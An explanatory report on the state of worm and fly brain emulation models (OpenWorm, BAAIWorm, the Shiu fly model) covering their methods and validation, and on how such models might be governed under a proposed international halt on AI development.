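# The status of worm, fly and mouse brain emulations under an AI moratorium

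## What an animal brain emulation is, and why a halt on AI would have to deal with it

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces an animal's behavior by simulating, at some chosen level of detail, the processes in the brain that cause it. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, the adult fruit fly about 140,000 and the mouse about 70 million, compared with about 86 billion in a human. So far, researchers have built basic models of all or most of the neurons of the worm and the fly, and models of parts of the mouse brain. A few of these models now control simulated bodies.

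*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the field's main survey, estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The field gets attention beyond neuroscience because an emulated human brain would be a kind of artificial intelligence, and because some people hope to build one during an international halt on the development of more capable general AI. No such halt is in force as of December 2026. The most detailed proposal for one is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published in 2025.

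### How researchers build a brain model

Work on an emulation usually starts with a dead brain. Researchers stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph every section with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost roughly $16,500 per neuron in today's money; recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In September 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain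 and central nervous system*.

A connectome is a table of synapse counts. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) uses A_ij for the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a plus or minus sign if the map separates excitatory from inhibitory connections. The table leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how each neuron responds electrically to its inputs. Electron microscopy also captures little of the chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse.

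So the modeler has to choose equations for the neurons. A common choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

Here I is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the voltage V leaks back to its resting value V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, V resets, and every downstream neuron receives an input. In the simplest version, the input from neuron j to neuron i is g × A_ij, where g is one constant for the entire brain, and all neurons share the same threshold and τ. More detailed models split each neuron into several compartments and track the ion channels in its membrane, which requires many more parameter values.

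The hard part is getting the data to set those numbers. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times what a worm needs, yet there is still no convincing digital worm. To set the parameters properly, researchers need recordings of neuron activity in a living animal, and nobody has recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron. The best efforts reach about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. These recordings last minutes to hours, usually sample too slowly to catch single spikes, and mostly require an animal that cannot move freely. More than one set of parameters can fit even good recordings, so Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure what changes.

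When a modeler lacks the recordings to set a model's parameters, an optimization program can adjust them until the model performs well. This is called training. It differs from plasticity, the change in synapses through which an animal learns during its life, because a program outside the model makes the adjustments. A trained model may have no plasticity when it runs. Training a model to match recorded neurons gives some reason to think it resembles the animal, but training it to win a game shows only that its wiring and adjustable parameters together can win the game.

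The next step is to give the model a body. This requires an interface, a set of rules that turn events in the world into activity in sensory neurons, and activity in motor neurons into movement. If the movements change what the senses receive next, the model runs in a closed loop. The recent fly map helps because it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries motor signals to the body. A working loop is still difficult to get. Within days of the September announcement, hobbyists had posted videos of "fly brains" playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations whose code was available did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator acknowledged that it was overtrained on one track and did not carry over to others, so it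 hardly used its visual input. In Mineault's words, "the connectome is beside the point" in projects that put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself by training.

The last step is to compare the model with the animal. Researchers have no agreed set of tests for this, but they can check the model against neural recordings not used to fit it, against the effects of silencing particular neurons, or, once the model has a body, against behavior. Behavior is the easiest to show on video but the weakest evidence, because a good controller of any design can make a simulated fly walk.

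### Simulation, emulation and the minimum

Because of that weakness, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, two words that many people use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the causes inside. An emulation produces the same outputs because the processes that cause them in the brain also run inside the model, down to the level of biological detail the modeler has chosen. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which holds far too little information to determine what the diarist's brain was like. The model may write just like the diarist, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

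The survey applies the distinction by grading models on seven biological scales and marking the minimum needed to count as an emulation, which it calls a "minimal brain emulation". The later website version, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, describes that minimum in words. The table shows it between the two ends of each scale.

| Scale | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation | Most detailed level |
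|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Approximately all | Roughly the whole body's |
| Cell types | One | Diverse | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Neuron model | Unspecified | At least point neurons | Neurons with several compartments |
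| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | None | Not on the list | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how circuits respond) | None | Not on the list | Several interacting systems with feedback |

The plasticity row will matter a good deal to any regulator, because a model can meet the minimum with every synapse frozen, and such a model will never learn anything, however long it runs. The minimum doesn't require a body either. The survey grades behavior on separate scales, including how long a model can go on learning and whether it copes with situations unlike those its makers fitted it to, so a model could do well on biology and still show very few behaviors. A model that meets the minimum is a candidate emulation, and its accuracy still has to be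 measured.

Other definitions are stricter. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons reserves the phrase "biologically faithful" for models that add full plasticity, neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. *Building Brains on a Computer* has a looser list that includes plasticity and modulatory systems, and Schons concludes there that no existing model has every component. A headline about an emulated fly can therefore be defensible under the minimal definition but wrong under the stricter ones.

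"Whole brain" has a similar problem. The survey as first published applies the term to a model with at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons, while the definition on the website requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The best-known fly brain model has a little over 127,000 of roughly 140,000 neurons, or about 91 percent, so it meets only the first definition. This report uses the 90 percent threshold from here on, mainly because neuroscientists already call that fly model a whole-brain model.

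### Why a halt raises the question

People who want a halt on AI want it partly to gain time. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk, argues for a global treaty on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere and that learning to build AI safely may take a long time. Working on emulation is one possible use of that time.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has run workshops on emulation, describes it as a promising way to get "human-aligned software intelligence" directly from human brains. The hope is that if emulation came before general AI of the usual kind, the world would already have trustworthy digital minds when it faced untrustworthy ones. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists several advantages. An emulation might be easier to interpret than other AI,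 because people have long experience of understanding human minds, and it might keep human motives. People would also have warning, because researchers would very likely emulate simple animals such as the worm well before a human.

In the same profile, 80,000 Hours also describes the risks of emulation. Human motives might not survive in such an alien environment, and humans are often selfish and cruel to begin with. The research could feed into less safe kinds of AI. Emulations might also fail to remove the danger from those other kinds, leaving the world with two risky transitions instead of one. 80,000 Hours favors research on how to govern emulation but is unsure whether anyone should speed up emulation's development.

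Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human brain emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though it could quite possibly take 20 to 50 years longer. All of this depends on first succeeding with a much smaller brain. The emulation would be of a generic human brain, not a particular person's. *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (Muir, 2026) reports a similar outlook from the Allen Institute in Seattle, with a small animal's brain function simulated within several years and a human's perhaps within our lifetime. The investigator it features, Anton Arkhipov, also co-authored the 2025 survey, so this is hardly an independent estimate.

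Given dates like these, a skeptical assessment from 2026 argues that emulation would have little effect on how the world gets through the arrival of advanced AI unless a halt is holding other AI back. Without a halt, the assessment expects general AI to come first. Even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would then take roughly another year, because tissue has to be fixed and scanned, lab-grown neurons take months to mature, and the method would have to be tested on a mouse before a person. Each emulation would run at up to about five times human speed, occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (one is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip), and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. AI systems would do the same mental work for a tiny fraction of the price.

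The assessment gives such worlds a 1 percent chance, based on a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they are, a 10 percent chance that world politics would allow a moratorium. Even in such a world, money spent now would add little. Suppose a halt has a constant chance h of collapsing in any month, and emulations take T = 12 months to build once the tools exist. Finishing them Δ months sooner helps only if the halt would have collapsed between the earlier finish date and the later one, which has a probability of about hΔ × e^(−hT). This probability is highest at h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The assessment estimates that $100 million spent before general AI arrives gains about 0.3 months, so the chance that the spending helps is at most about 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or just under 1 percent.

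The two 10 percent figures are guesses, and a reader who thinks a halt is more likely can scale the answer up. The structure of the argument is more reliable, and some supporters accept it. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, which suggests that AI predictions of biochemistry could replace much of the scanning, acknowledges that the plan "requires something like an AI pause to work." Both camps expect emulation to matter most under a halt.

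The low odds of a halt being agreed don't matter to the people drafting it, since their rules would apply only if it were. Under a halt, brain emulation could be one of the few remaining routes to a new kind of powerful mind, and money and talent shut out of ordinary AI might well move toward it. The worm, fly and mouse models are tests along that route, and they would be running from the first day of the halt. They are also hard to write rules for. Insect-scale models fit on a laptop, while Schons estimates that even a simple human-scale one would take about 20,000 GPUs, so a limit on computing power alone would cover human-scale models but miss the insect-scale work that comes first.

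Whether that gap is harmless depends on whether any of these models is an autonomous agent, with something like goals that it pursues in situations its makers did not set up, or only a circuit that responds when someone stimulates it. It also depends on whether an engineer could turn such a model into a capable controller for a robot, a vehicle or a weapon. The Doom and Beat Saber videos seemed to show a less serious version of this. These two factors determine what oversight each model needs under a halt, and at which milestone a worm, fly or mouse emulation should start to need more.

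## The worm: OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

*C. elegans* is a soil worm about a millimeter long that feeds on bacteria. The biologist John White began mapping its nervous system by hand in the 1970s and published the map in 1986. The worm has 302 neurons and more than 7,000 synapses, according to Larson's *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* (2026). Forty years later, nobody has turned the map into a model that the field accepts as an emulation. Two projects, OpenWorm and BAAIWorm, have tried to simulate the whole worm, including its body. Volunteers started OpenWorm in 2011, and a team in Beijing published BAAIWorm in 2024.

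### Why the wiring is not enough

The worm's connectome doesn't include the strengths of the synapses. It also often doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so modelers guess which from the chemical that the sending neuron releases.

The neurons themselves are also poorly understood. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found direct electrical recordings for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels. Where recordings are missing, researchers often estimate a channel's behavior from related channels in other species. Most worm neurons seem to signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly, so the spiking neuron model from the previous section fits them poorly. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document, states that worm neurons do not fire action potentials (spikes), but the project's *Master Reference List* includes a 2018 paper showing that one type of smell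 neuron does.

A lot of signaling also bypasses the synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act on cells the neuron doesn't touch. The worm has more than 250 of them, and a 2023 map shows 31,479 interactions between peptides and receptors, over four times the number of synapses. The worm also uses a dopamine circuit to adjust its crawling speed when it finds food, so a model without dopamine will not reproduce that change. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) made this point about their own early simulations in *OpenWorm*.

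The best evidence that these omissions matter comes from a 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues, who used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the other neurons responded. The experiment covered 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the roughly 91,000 directed pairs that the worm's 302 neurons can form. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signal flow in the experiment often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because of signaling outside the synapses.

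Passive recording can't easily fill this gap, so researchers have to stimulate the neurons. If neurons A and B become active together, A may be driving B, B may be driving A, or a third neuron may be driving both. For this reason, Kording writes in *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans* that estimating neurons' influences from observed activity is generally "ill-posed".

### OpenWorm

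OpenWorm set out to build the first detailed biophysical simulation of the worm. By 2018 it had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central funding. The two main parts of its simulation are c302, a neural model, and Sibernetic, a model of the body and its surroundings.

c302 is a program that generates models. The user chooses which neurons to include and one of four levels of detail:

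- Level A uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.
- Level B adds a measure of each neuron's firing rate, and electrical contacts between neurons (gap junctions).
- Level C gives every neuron ion channels but only one compartment.
- Level D splits the neurons into several compartments.

The current default is a variant of level C in which synapses transmit continuously, not only when a neuron spikes. At every level, all neurons share a single set of cell parameters (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018, *c302*). By default, the strength of a connection is the number of contacts times a constant, as in the simple model from the previous section, but with separate constants for excitatory synapses, inhibitory synapses and gap junctions. An example from 2018 uses 0.01 nanosiemens per contact, so 13 contacts have a strength of 0.13 nanosiemens. The project's 2026 roadmap gives a baseline of 0.09.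 Both constants are placeholders, because the connectome does not contain connection strengths.

Gleeson and colleagues tested c302 on forward crawling and had to set much of the model by hand. Their circuit had 39 neurons: two command neurons that are active when the worm moves forward, 18 excitatory motor neurons and 19 inhibitory ones. They gave all synapses the same weight and assumed which ones excite and which inhibit. They fed current into the command neurons throughout the run and sent rhythmic pulses into the first two motor neurons in the chain, to stand in for a pattern generator that the worm may or may not have. They also sent rhythmic pulses directly to the head muscles, and added links between neighboring motor neurons to imitate the stretch sense that helps a bend travel down the body.

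Over five simulated seconds, waves of muscle activity moved from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. The circuit passed the wave along, but the modelers supplied its rhythm and the signal to move forward.

Sibernetic represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. *DD001* (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026) divides these into the liquid inside the body, the elastic body wall and the environment. The program calculates how the particles push on their neighbors, moves them all a tiny step, and repeats. Larson, Khayrulin and Palyanov made the simulated body crawl and swim by varying the pattern of muscle activation and the viscosity of the surroundings. This is decent evidence that the body physics is right, but it provides little evidence about the nervous system, because Sibernetic will accept a muscle pattern from any source.

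To couple the two parts, c302 calculates the voltage of each muscle cell and, from that, its calcium level. Sibernetic converts the calcium level into a contraction force, and the contractions bend the body. Information flows only from c302 to Sibernetic. In the 2018 version that Sarma and colleagues describe, the modelers set the neurons' activity manually, and nothing that happened to the body reached the sensory neurons. OpenWorm is therefore an embodied model without a closed loop, and it does not back away from a tap on the head as a real worm does.

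Sarma and colleagues called the simulation's level of detail "inadequate for biological research", and progress since then has been slow. The model in the roadmap that OpenWorm (2026) published in February still has 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and one-way coupling. OpenWorm describes 15-millisecond runs that produce movement and claims that speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15 percent of a real worm's, but it is hard to give this claim much weight.

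A crawling worm takes far longer than 15 milliseconds to complete one wave, so a run of that length is too short to measure a wave frequency. The same roadmap lists the toolbox for comparing the model with real worms as broken. Longer runs are possible, since an earlier release included a movie of five simulated seconds, but the current video software runs out of memory after two.

The roadmap set four targets for 2026. By mid-June the project would restore automated validation. By late June it would check machine-learning predictions of ion channel behavior against measurements, as a fallback in case the next step failed. By September it would replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes, using gene expression to estimate each class's properties. By December it would add neuropeptides and a closed loop for touch, so that a tap on the head makes the worm reverse within a second.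 As of early December there is no public sign that OpenWorm has met any of these targets.

The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of people. OpenWorm's estimates for the mid-June target add up to only about 133 hours of work, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two critical maintainer roles as vacant. In May, White gave OpenWorm his share of the 2026 Wiley Prize, the project's largest single gift ever. The money will go to an updated online worm atlas and to student travel, so it won't speed up work on the simulation much.

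### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm addresses two of OpenWorm's main weaknesses, its uniform synapses and lack of sensory feedback. Lei Ma's team published it in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the team's own summary from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulation of the entire 302-neuron nervous system. Each neuron has several compartments for its dendrites, cell body and axon, and the synapses and gap junctions sit on these branches.

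The BAAIWorm team repeatedly adjusted connection weights, synaptic delays and other parameters until the model's electrical behavior matched data from real worms. OpenWorm, which plans to adopt the method for synapse strengths, describes it as gradient descent on whole-brain recordings. In gradient descent, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the mismatch between model and data, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. OpenWorm lists fitting all 302 neurons as an extension of the method, which suggests that BAAIWorm's fit covered fewer.

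The model's fit to neural recordings is some evidence that it resembles the worm. Kording's objection still applies to the extent that the recordings show only which neurons are active together, and the fitting program may have produced weights that differ from the worm's.

The body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra with 96 muscles, arranged for convenience in four groups of 24; the real worm has 95 muscles. The model calculates thrust and drag at the body's surface, which takes much less computing than simulating all the surrounding fluid. The environment contains a gradient of food concentration. The local concentration feeds into the sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the body's movement changes the local concentration, which closes the loop. The resulting locomotion is wormlike and responds to the food gradient. The team acknowledges that the sensory input is simplified.

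The team also altered synaptic connections in the model, which changed both the neural control of movement and the movement itself. This shows that the network contributes to the model's behavior, but not that the same connections do the same job in a living worm, because damage to almost any fitted network will change what it does. It would be more informative to compare the model with a rewired control fitted to the same recordings, and with a real worm given the same alteration.

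BAAIWorm's synaptic weights are fitted before the simulated worm starts to move, and the team describes no process that changes them afterward, so the model cannot learn.

### The proposal to measure a whole worm

OpenWorm and BAAIWorm both depend on data that different laboratories collected from different animals. Boyden and Kording (2025) argue in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that the existing datasets are too small for a whole-worm model, and that they are hard to combine because the data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different worms. They propose measuring all three in each of many animals.

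Researchers would first use light to activate single neurons or small groups of neurons in a living worm while imaging the rest of its nervous system. They would repeat this until they had mapped how each neuron responds to its inputs. This would extend Randi and colleagues' experiments on neurons in the worm's head. The researchers would then preserve the worm, physically expand its tissue so that a microscope can make out fine detail, and map its wiring and the molecules at each location.

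The map of responses would be enough for a first model, with one measured input-output function per neuron. The molecular map has a more ambitious purpose, which is to help researchers learn how the molecules in a neuron determine its electrical behavior, so that they could start to predict that behavior from preserved tissue. This would help greatly with larger brains, where stimulating every neuron in a living animal is much harder. It is not yet known whether the molecules carry enough information for this, and the worm is probably the cheapest animal in which to find out.

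Boyden and Kording would judge the model by whether it predicts experiments. For instance, researchers could remove an ion channel from the model and compare the result with a worm gene-edited to lack the same channel, or they could stimulate the same neuron in the model and in a real worm.

Other people have proposed different standards. OpenWorm plans to require a correlation above 0.5 between the simulated responses and those that Randi and colleagues measured. That is a modest threshold, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* says a simulation should replicate the nervous system's function and reliably predict its future activity. Szigeti and colleagues describe a version of the Turing test, based on an idea from the computer scientist David Harel, in which an expert chooses the conditions and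 measurements, receives unlabeled data from a real worm and a simulated one, and tries to tell which is which. A pass applies only to the conditions the expert chose.

Predicting the effects of new interventions is the most convincing of these standards, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reviews earlier models of the worm's switches between forward and backward crawling, some of which rely on built-in randomness and others on deterministic chaos. Both kinds can reproduce the switching, but they might predict different effects for an intervention that the modelers had not used for fitting.

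### What the worm models can and cannot do

OpenWorm's default model has the wiring and all the neurons required by the previous section's minimum standard, but not the cell types, because it has only one type of neuron. BAAIWorm comes closer to the standard. If it includes all or nearly all of the neurons, it is a reasonable candidate for a minimal emulation, though no one has yet shown that it predicts how a living worm responds to experimental interventions.

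OpenWorm can make a simulated body bend and crawl when its operators supply the driving input, and BAAIWorm can move in response to one kind of sensory signal. Researchers can cut a connection in either model and see what happens, which helps them generate hypotheses. Neither model has shown anything close to the worm's full range of behavior, which includes escaping from touch, laying eggs and acting differently when hungry. Engineers have also built robot controllers and AI networks inspired by worm circuits, but the performance of those systems is not evidence that either whole-worm model is accurate.

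The simulations differ most clearly from the animal in learning. A real worm learns to avoid the smell of a harmful bacterium after four hours of exposure to it (Liu, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *From small brains to smart machines*). Worms also remember the salt concentration they grew up in and seek it out. *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis* (Hironaka and Sumi, 2025) models that memory in a minimal circuit built around a single salt-sensing neuron. Adding the memory to a whole-worm model would require knowing how experience changes the synapses in the rest of the network, and researchers have not yet measured even the resting strengths of those synapses.

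## The fly brain model that predicts behavior without a body

Unmeasured synapse strengths have held back models of the worm. Researchers haven't measured the fly's synapse strengths either, and its brain has over 400 times as many neurons. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) assumed that every synapse in the fly's brain has the same strength, then checked the resulting model against experiments on living flies. Despite this simplification, the model matched the feeding and grooming experiments surprisingly well.

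The model uses the FlyWire connectome, which Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. It maps the brain of one adult female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Biologists and volunteers spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of the neurons. Shiu and colleagues used an earlier release with 127,400 corrected neurons.

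The map leaves out electrical contacts between neurons, and only about 45 percent of the software-detected synapses have a receiving end attached to a corrected neuron. It also stops at the neck, so it includes the motor neurons that move the mouthparts but not those that move the legs or wings. Shiu and colleagues therefore started with feeding, where the whole pathway from taste neuron to motor neuron lies inside the map.

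### From synapse counts to spikes

Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, so the voltage V_i and input I_i of neuron i, both in millivolts, follow the equation from the first section:

τ dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest) + I_i

In this model the input also fades with time:

τ_s dI_i/dt = −I_i

The resting voltage V_rest is −52 mV, τ is 20 milliseconds, and τ_s, which sets how quickly the input fades, is 5 milliseconds. The threshold is −45 mV. After a spike the voltage resets to −52 mV, and the neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches other neurons after 1.8 milliseconds. If neuron j fired, the input to neuron i changes by

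s_j × A_ij × W

where A_ij is again the synapse count, s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and W is the strength of one synapse, 0.275 mV.

The model labels each neuron excitatory or inhibitory using transmitter predictions from Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*. They trained an image classifier on synapses whose transmitter was already known, then used it on the rest of the brain. In tests it identified the transmitter correctly for 87 percent of single synapses and 94 percent of neurons, though it recognized only a third of the known serotonin cell types. Shiu and colleagues count neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and when they made it excitatory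 instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

Shiu and colleagues tuned only one parameter in the model, W. They took the other constants from earlier recordings and models, and set W so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

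A small example shows how inputs add up. Suppose a resting neuron receives a sudden input I_0. Solving the two equations, with t in milliseconds, gives

V − V_rest = (I_0/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.157 × I_0, and the neuron needs 7 mV to fire.

- Neuron A, with 100 excitatory synapses onto the cell, fires alone. I_0 is 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV, so the voltage rises by at most 4.3 mV and the cell stays silent.
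- Neuron B, with 80 excitatory synapses, fires at the same moment as A. I_0 is now 49.5 mV, enough for a rise of 7.8 mV, so the cell fires after about 5 milliseconds.
- Neuron C, with 30 inhibitory synapses, fires along with A and B. I_0 drops to 41.25 mV, the rise peaks at 6.5 mV, and the cell stays silent.

In the model, a resting neuron fires when about 162 excitatory synapses act at once. Most connections in the fly's brain have fewer than ten synapses, so a neuron usually needs many active partners or rapid, repeated spikes to fire. Without outside input, all neurons stay at −52 mV and none fire.

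### What "predicts behavior" means

To run an experiment, a researcher chooses which neurons to stimulate, at what rate, and which others to silence. The program feeds random spikes at that average rate into the chosen neurons for one simulated second. It does this 30 times and returns each neuron's average firing rate. In the main feeding test, Shiu and colleagues counted any firing in MN9 as a prediction that a fly would extend its proboscis.

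So the model only predicts that a particular motor neuron will fire if certain sensory neurons do. It has no proboscis and gets no food when MN9 fires, so its output never changes its sensory input. It cannot predict when a fly will look for sugar, or what the fly will do after the first sip. Shiu and colleagues also don't trust the exact firing rates, so they rely on broad differences, such as whether adding a bitter taste makes MN9 fire less.

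### Tests against living flies

Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could make MN9 fire. Five of the ten are also necessary for a normal response to sugar in living flies, and the model correctly predicted this for three of them.

A larger test covered 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region, chosen without regard to what the model predicted. Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which light activated one cell type at a time, then watched for movement of the proboscis segment that MN9 controls. They stimulated the same cell types in the model at 50 Hz.

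| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 | 95 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or about 95 percent. Most of the cell types do not trigger proboscis extension, though, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. Ten of the model's eleven positive predictions were correct, which is more impressive, but it missed four of the 14 cell types that do trigger extension.

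The same caution applies to the overall score. Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions and found 91 percent correct, but the score falls to 84 percent when this screen is excluded.

The model also correctly predicted something researchers had not expected. Ir94e taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model they suppressed MN9, but unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they could not fully block the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated both kinds of neuron in living flies and found the same pattern.

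Grooming is a more independent test of the model, because Shiu and colleagues had set W using the feeding circuit. When something moves a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons at the base of the antennae can make the fly clean them with its front legs. Earlier experiments had found the main cell types that connect these neurons to the leg movements. Shiu and colleagues stimulated 147 of the touch neurons in the model and looked for neurons that could activate aDN1, one of the cells that carry the grooming command out of the brain. Only four could, and two of those had a very weak effect. The other two, aBN1 and aDN2, were already known parts of the circuit.

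Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to aBN1, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Judging by these counts, both should activate it, but in the model only the first group did so strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The difference may arise because the second group also excites three other neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three in the model, the second group could activate aBN1 too, but nobody has yet tried this in a fly. Since the map stops at the neck, "grooming" in the model means a command neuron firing without any leg movement.

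### How much of the success comes from the wiring

Shiu and colleagues tested whether the real wiring mattered by randomly shuffling the connection weights while keeping their overall distribution. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 Hz made MN9 fire in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 shuffled runs.

This comparison somewhat favors the real wiring, because Shiu and colleagues had chosen W to make this response work, and the shuffled brains used the same value. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, proves that choosing settings because the real wiring succeeds with them can make it look better than an equally good alternative. In Liu's model of the fly's memory center, one part of the real wiring beat a shuffled version by 0.09 in accuracy with inherited settings, but lost by 0.09 when Liu tuned each version separately within limits set by biological data.

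A fairer test of the fly model would set W separately for each shuffled brain. With a high enough W, many shuffled brains would probably make MN9 fire, but they seem unlikely to also get the other predictions right. The fly model's results don't depend on a precise value of W. Its accuracy across the 164 predictions was 85 percent with W reduced by 30 percent and 88 percent with W increased by 30 percent.

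Results from a second fly were more mixed. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same equations and W to a map of another female's brain and nerve cord. Stimulating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire, bitter input suppressed the response, and a rewired control gave no response. But MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz when the sugar neurons were stimulated at 200 Hz, and not at all at 100 Hz, the rate that Shiu and colleagues had used to set W. Stimulating the water-sensing neurons, which activates MN9 in the original model, did not activate it in this one. The software that made the second map seems to miss more synapses, at least in some cell types, so W may need a new value for each map.

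### Phantom, Usnea and what the model lacks

The cell types that the model missed in the feeding screen include two called Phantom and Usnea. Both trigger proboscis extension in living flies.

Phantom is inhibitory. It connects strongly to a second inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which connects to Roundup, a neuron that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup, and that Phantom triggers extension by silencing Scapula. The model can't reproduce this because Scapula is silent in it to begin with, and it will fail in the same way on any circuit that works by silencing an active inhibitory neuron.

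Minnick and colleagues added background activity to their model by giving every neuron random input at 2 Hz. Some neurons that steer walking began to suppress leg activity on their own side, as they do in real flies, but the response of MN9 to sugar fell below the threshold for a pass. A better model would probably need the right background rate for each cell type, which researchers would have to measure.

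The model seems to get Usnea wrong because it leaves out neuropeptides, which Usnea probably relies on. When Shiu and colleagues reduced the activity of a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved much as if Usnea had been silenced. The model also leaves out other neuromodulation, treating dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters.

The model has no internal state such as hunger or thirst. In a real fly, hunger changes how strongly sugar-sensing neurons respond, and thirst does the same for water-sensing neurons. Before their water experiments, Shiu and colleagues kept the flies in a dry chamber for three hours. A modeler can imitate thirst by stimulating the water-sensing neurons faster.

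The model's neurons also differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Like OpenWorm's default model, it therefore falls short of a "minimal brain emulation", a standard set by Zanichelli and colleagues in a survey that Shiu co-authored.

Finally, the synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. This is fairly easy to alter. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added a learning rule to 18,674 connections in the memory center, which run from neurons that encode odors to neurons that influence approach and avoidance. Each time an odor came with punishment, a connection weakened by

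η × e × d × w_0

where e is the firing rate of the odor neuron, d is the firing rate of a group of dopamine neurons that signal punishment, w_0 is the connection's original weight and η is a small constant. After 30 pairings, the response of the approach neurons to the punished odor had fallen from 11.3 Hz to 0.3 Hz, while responses to two other odors changed little.

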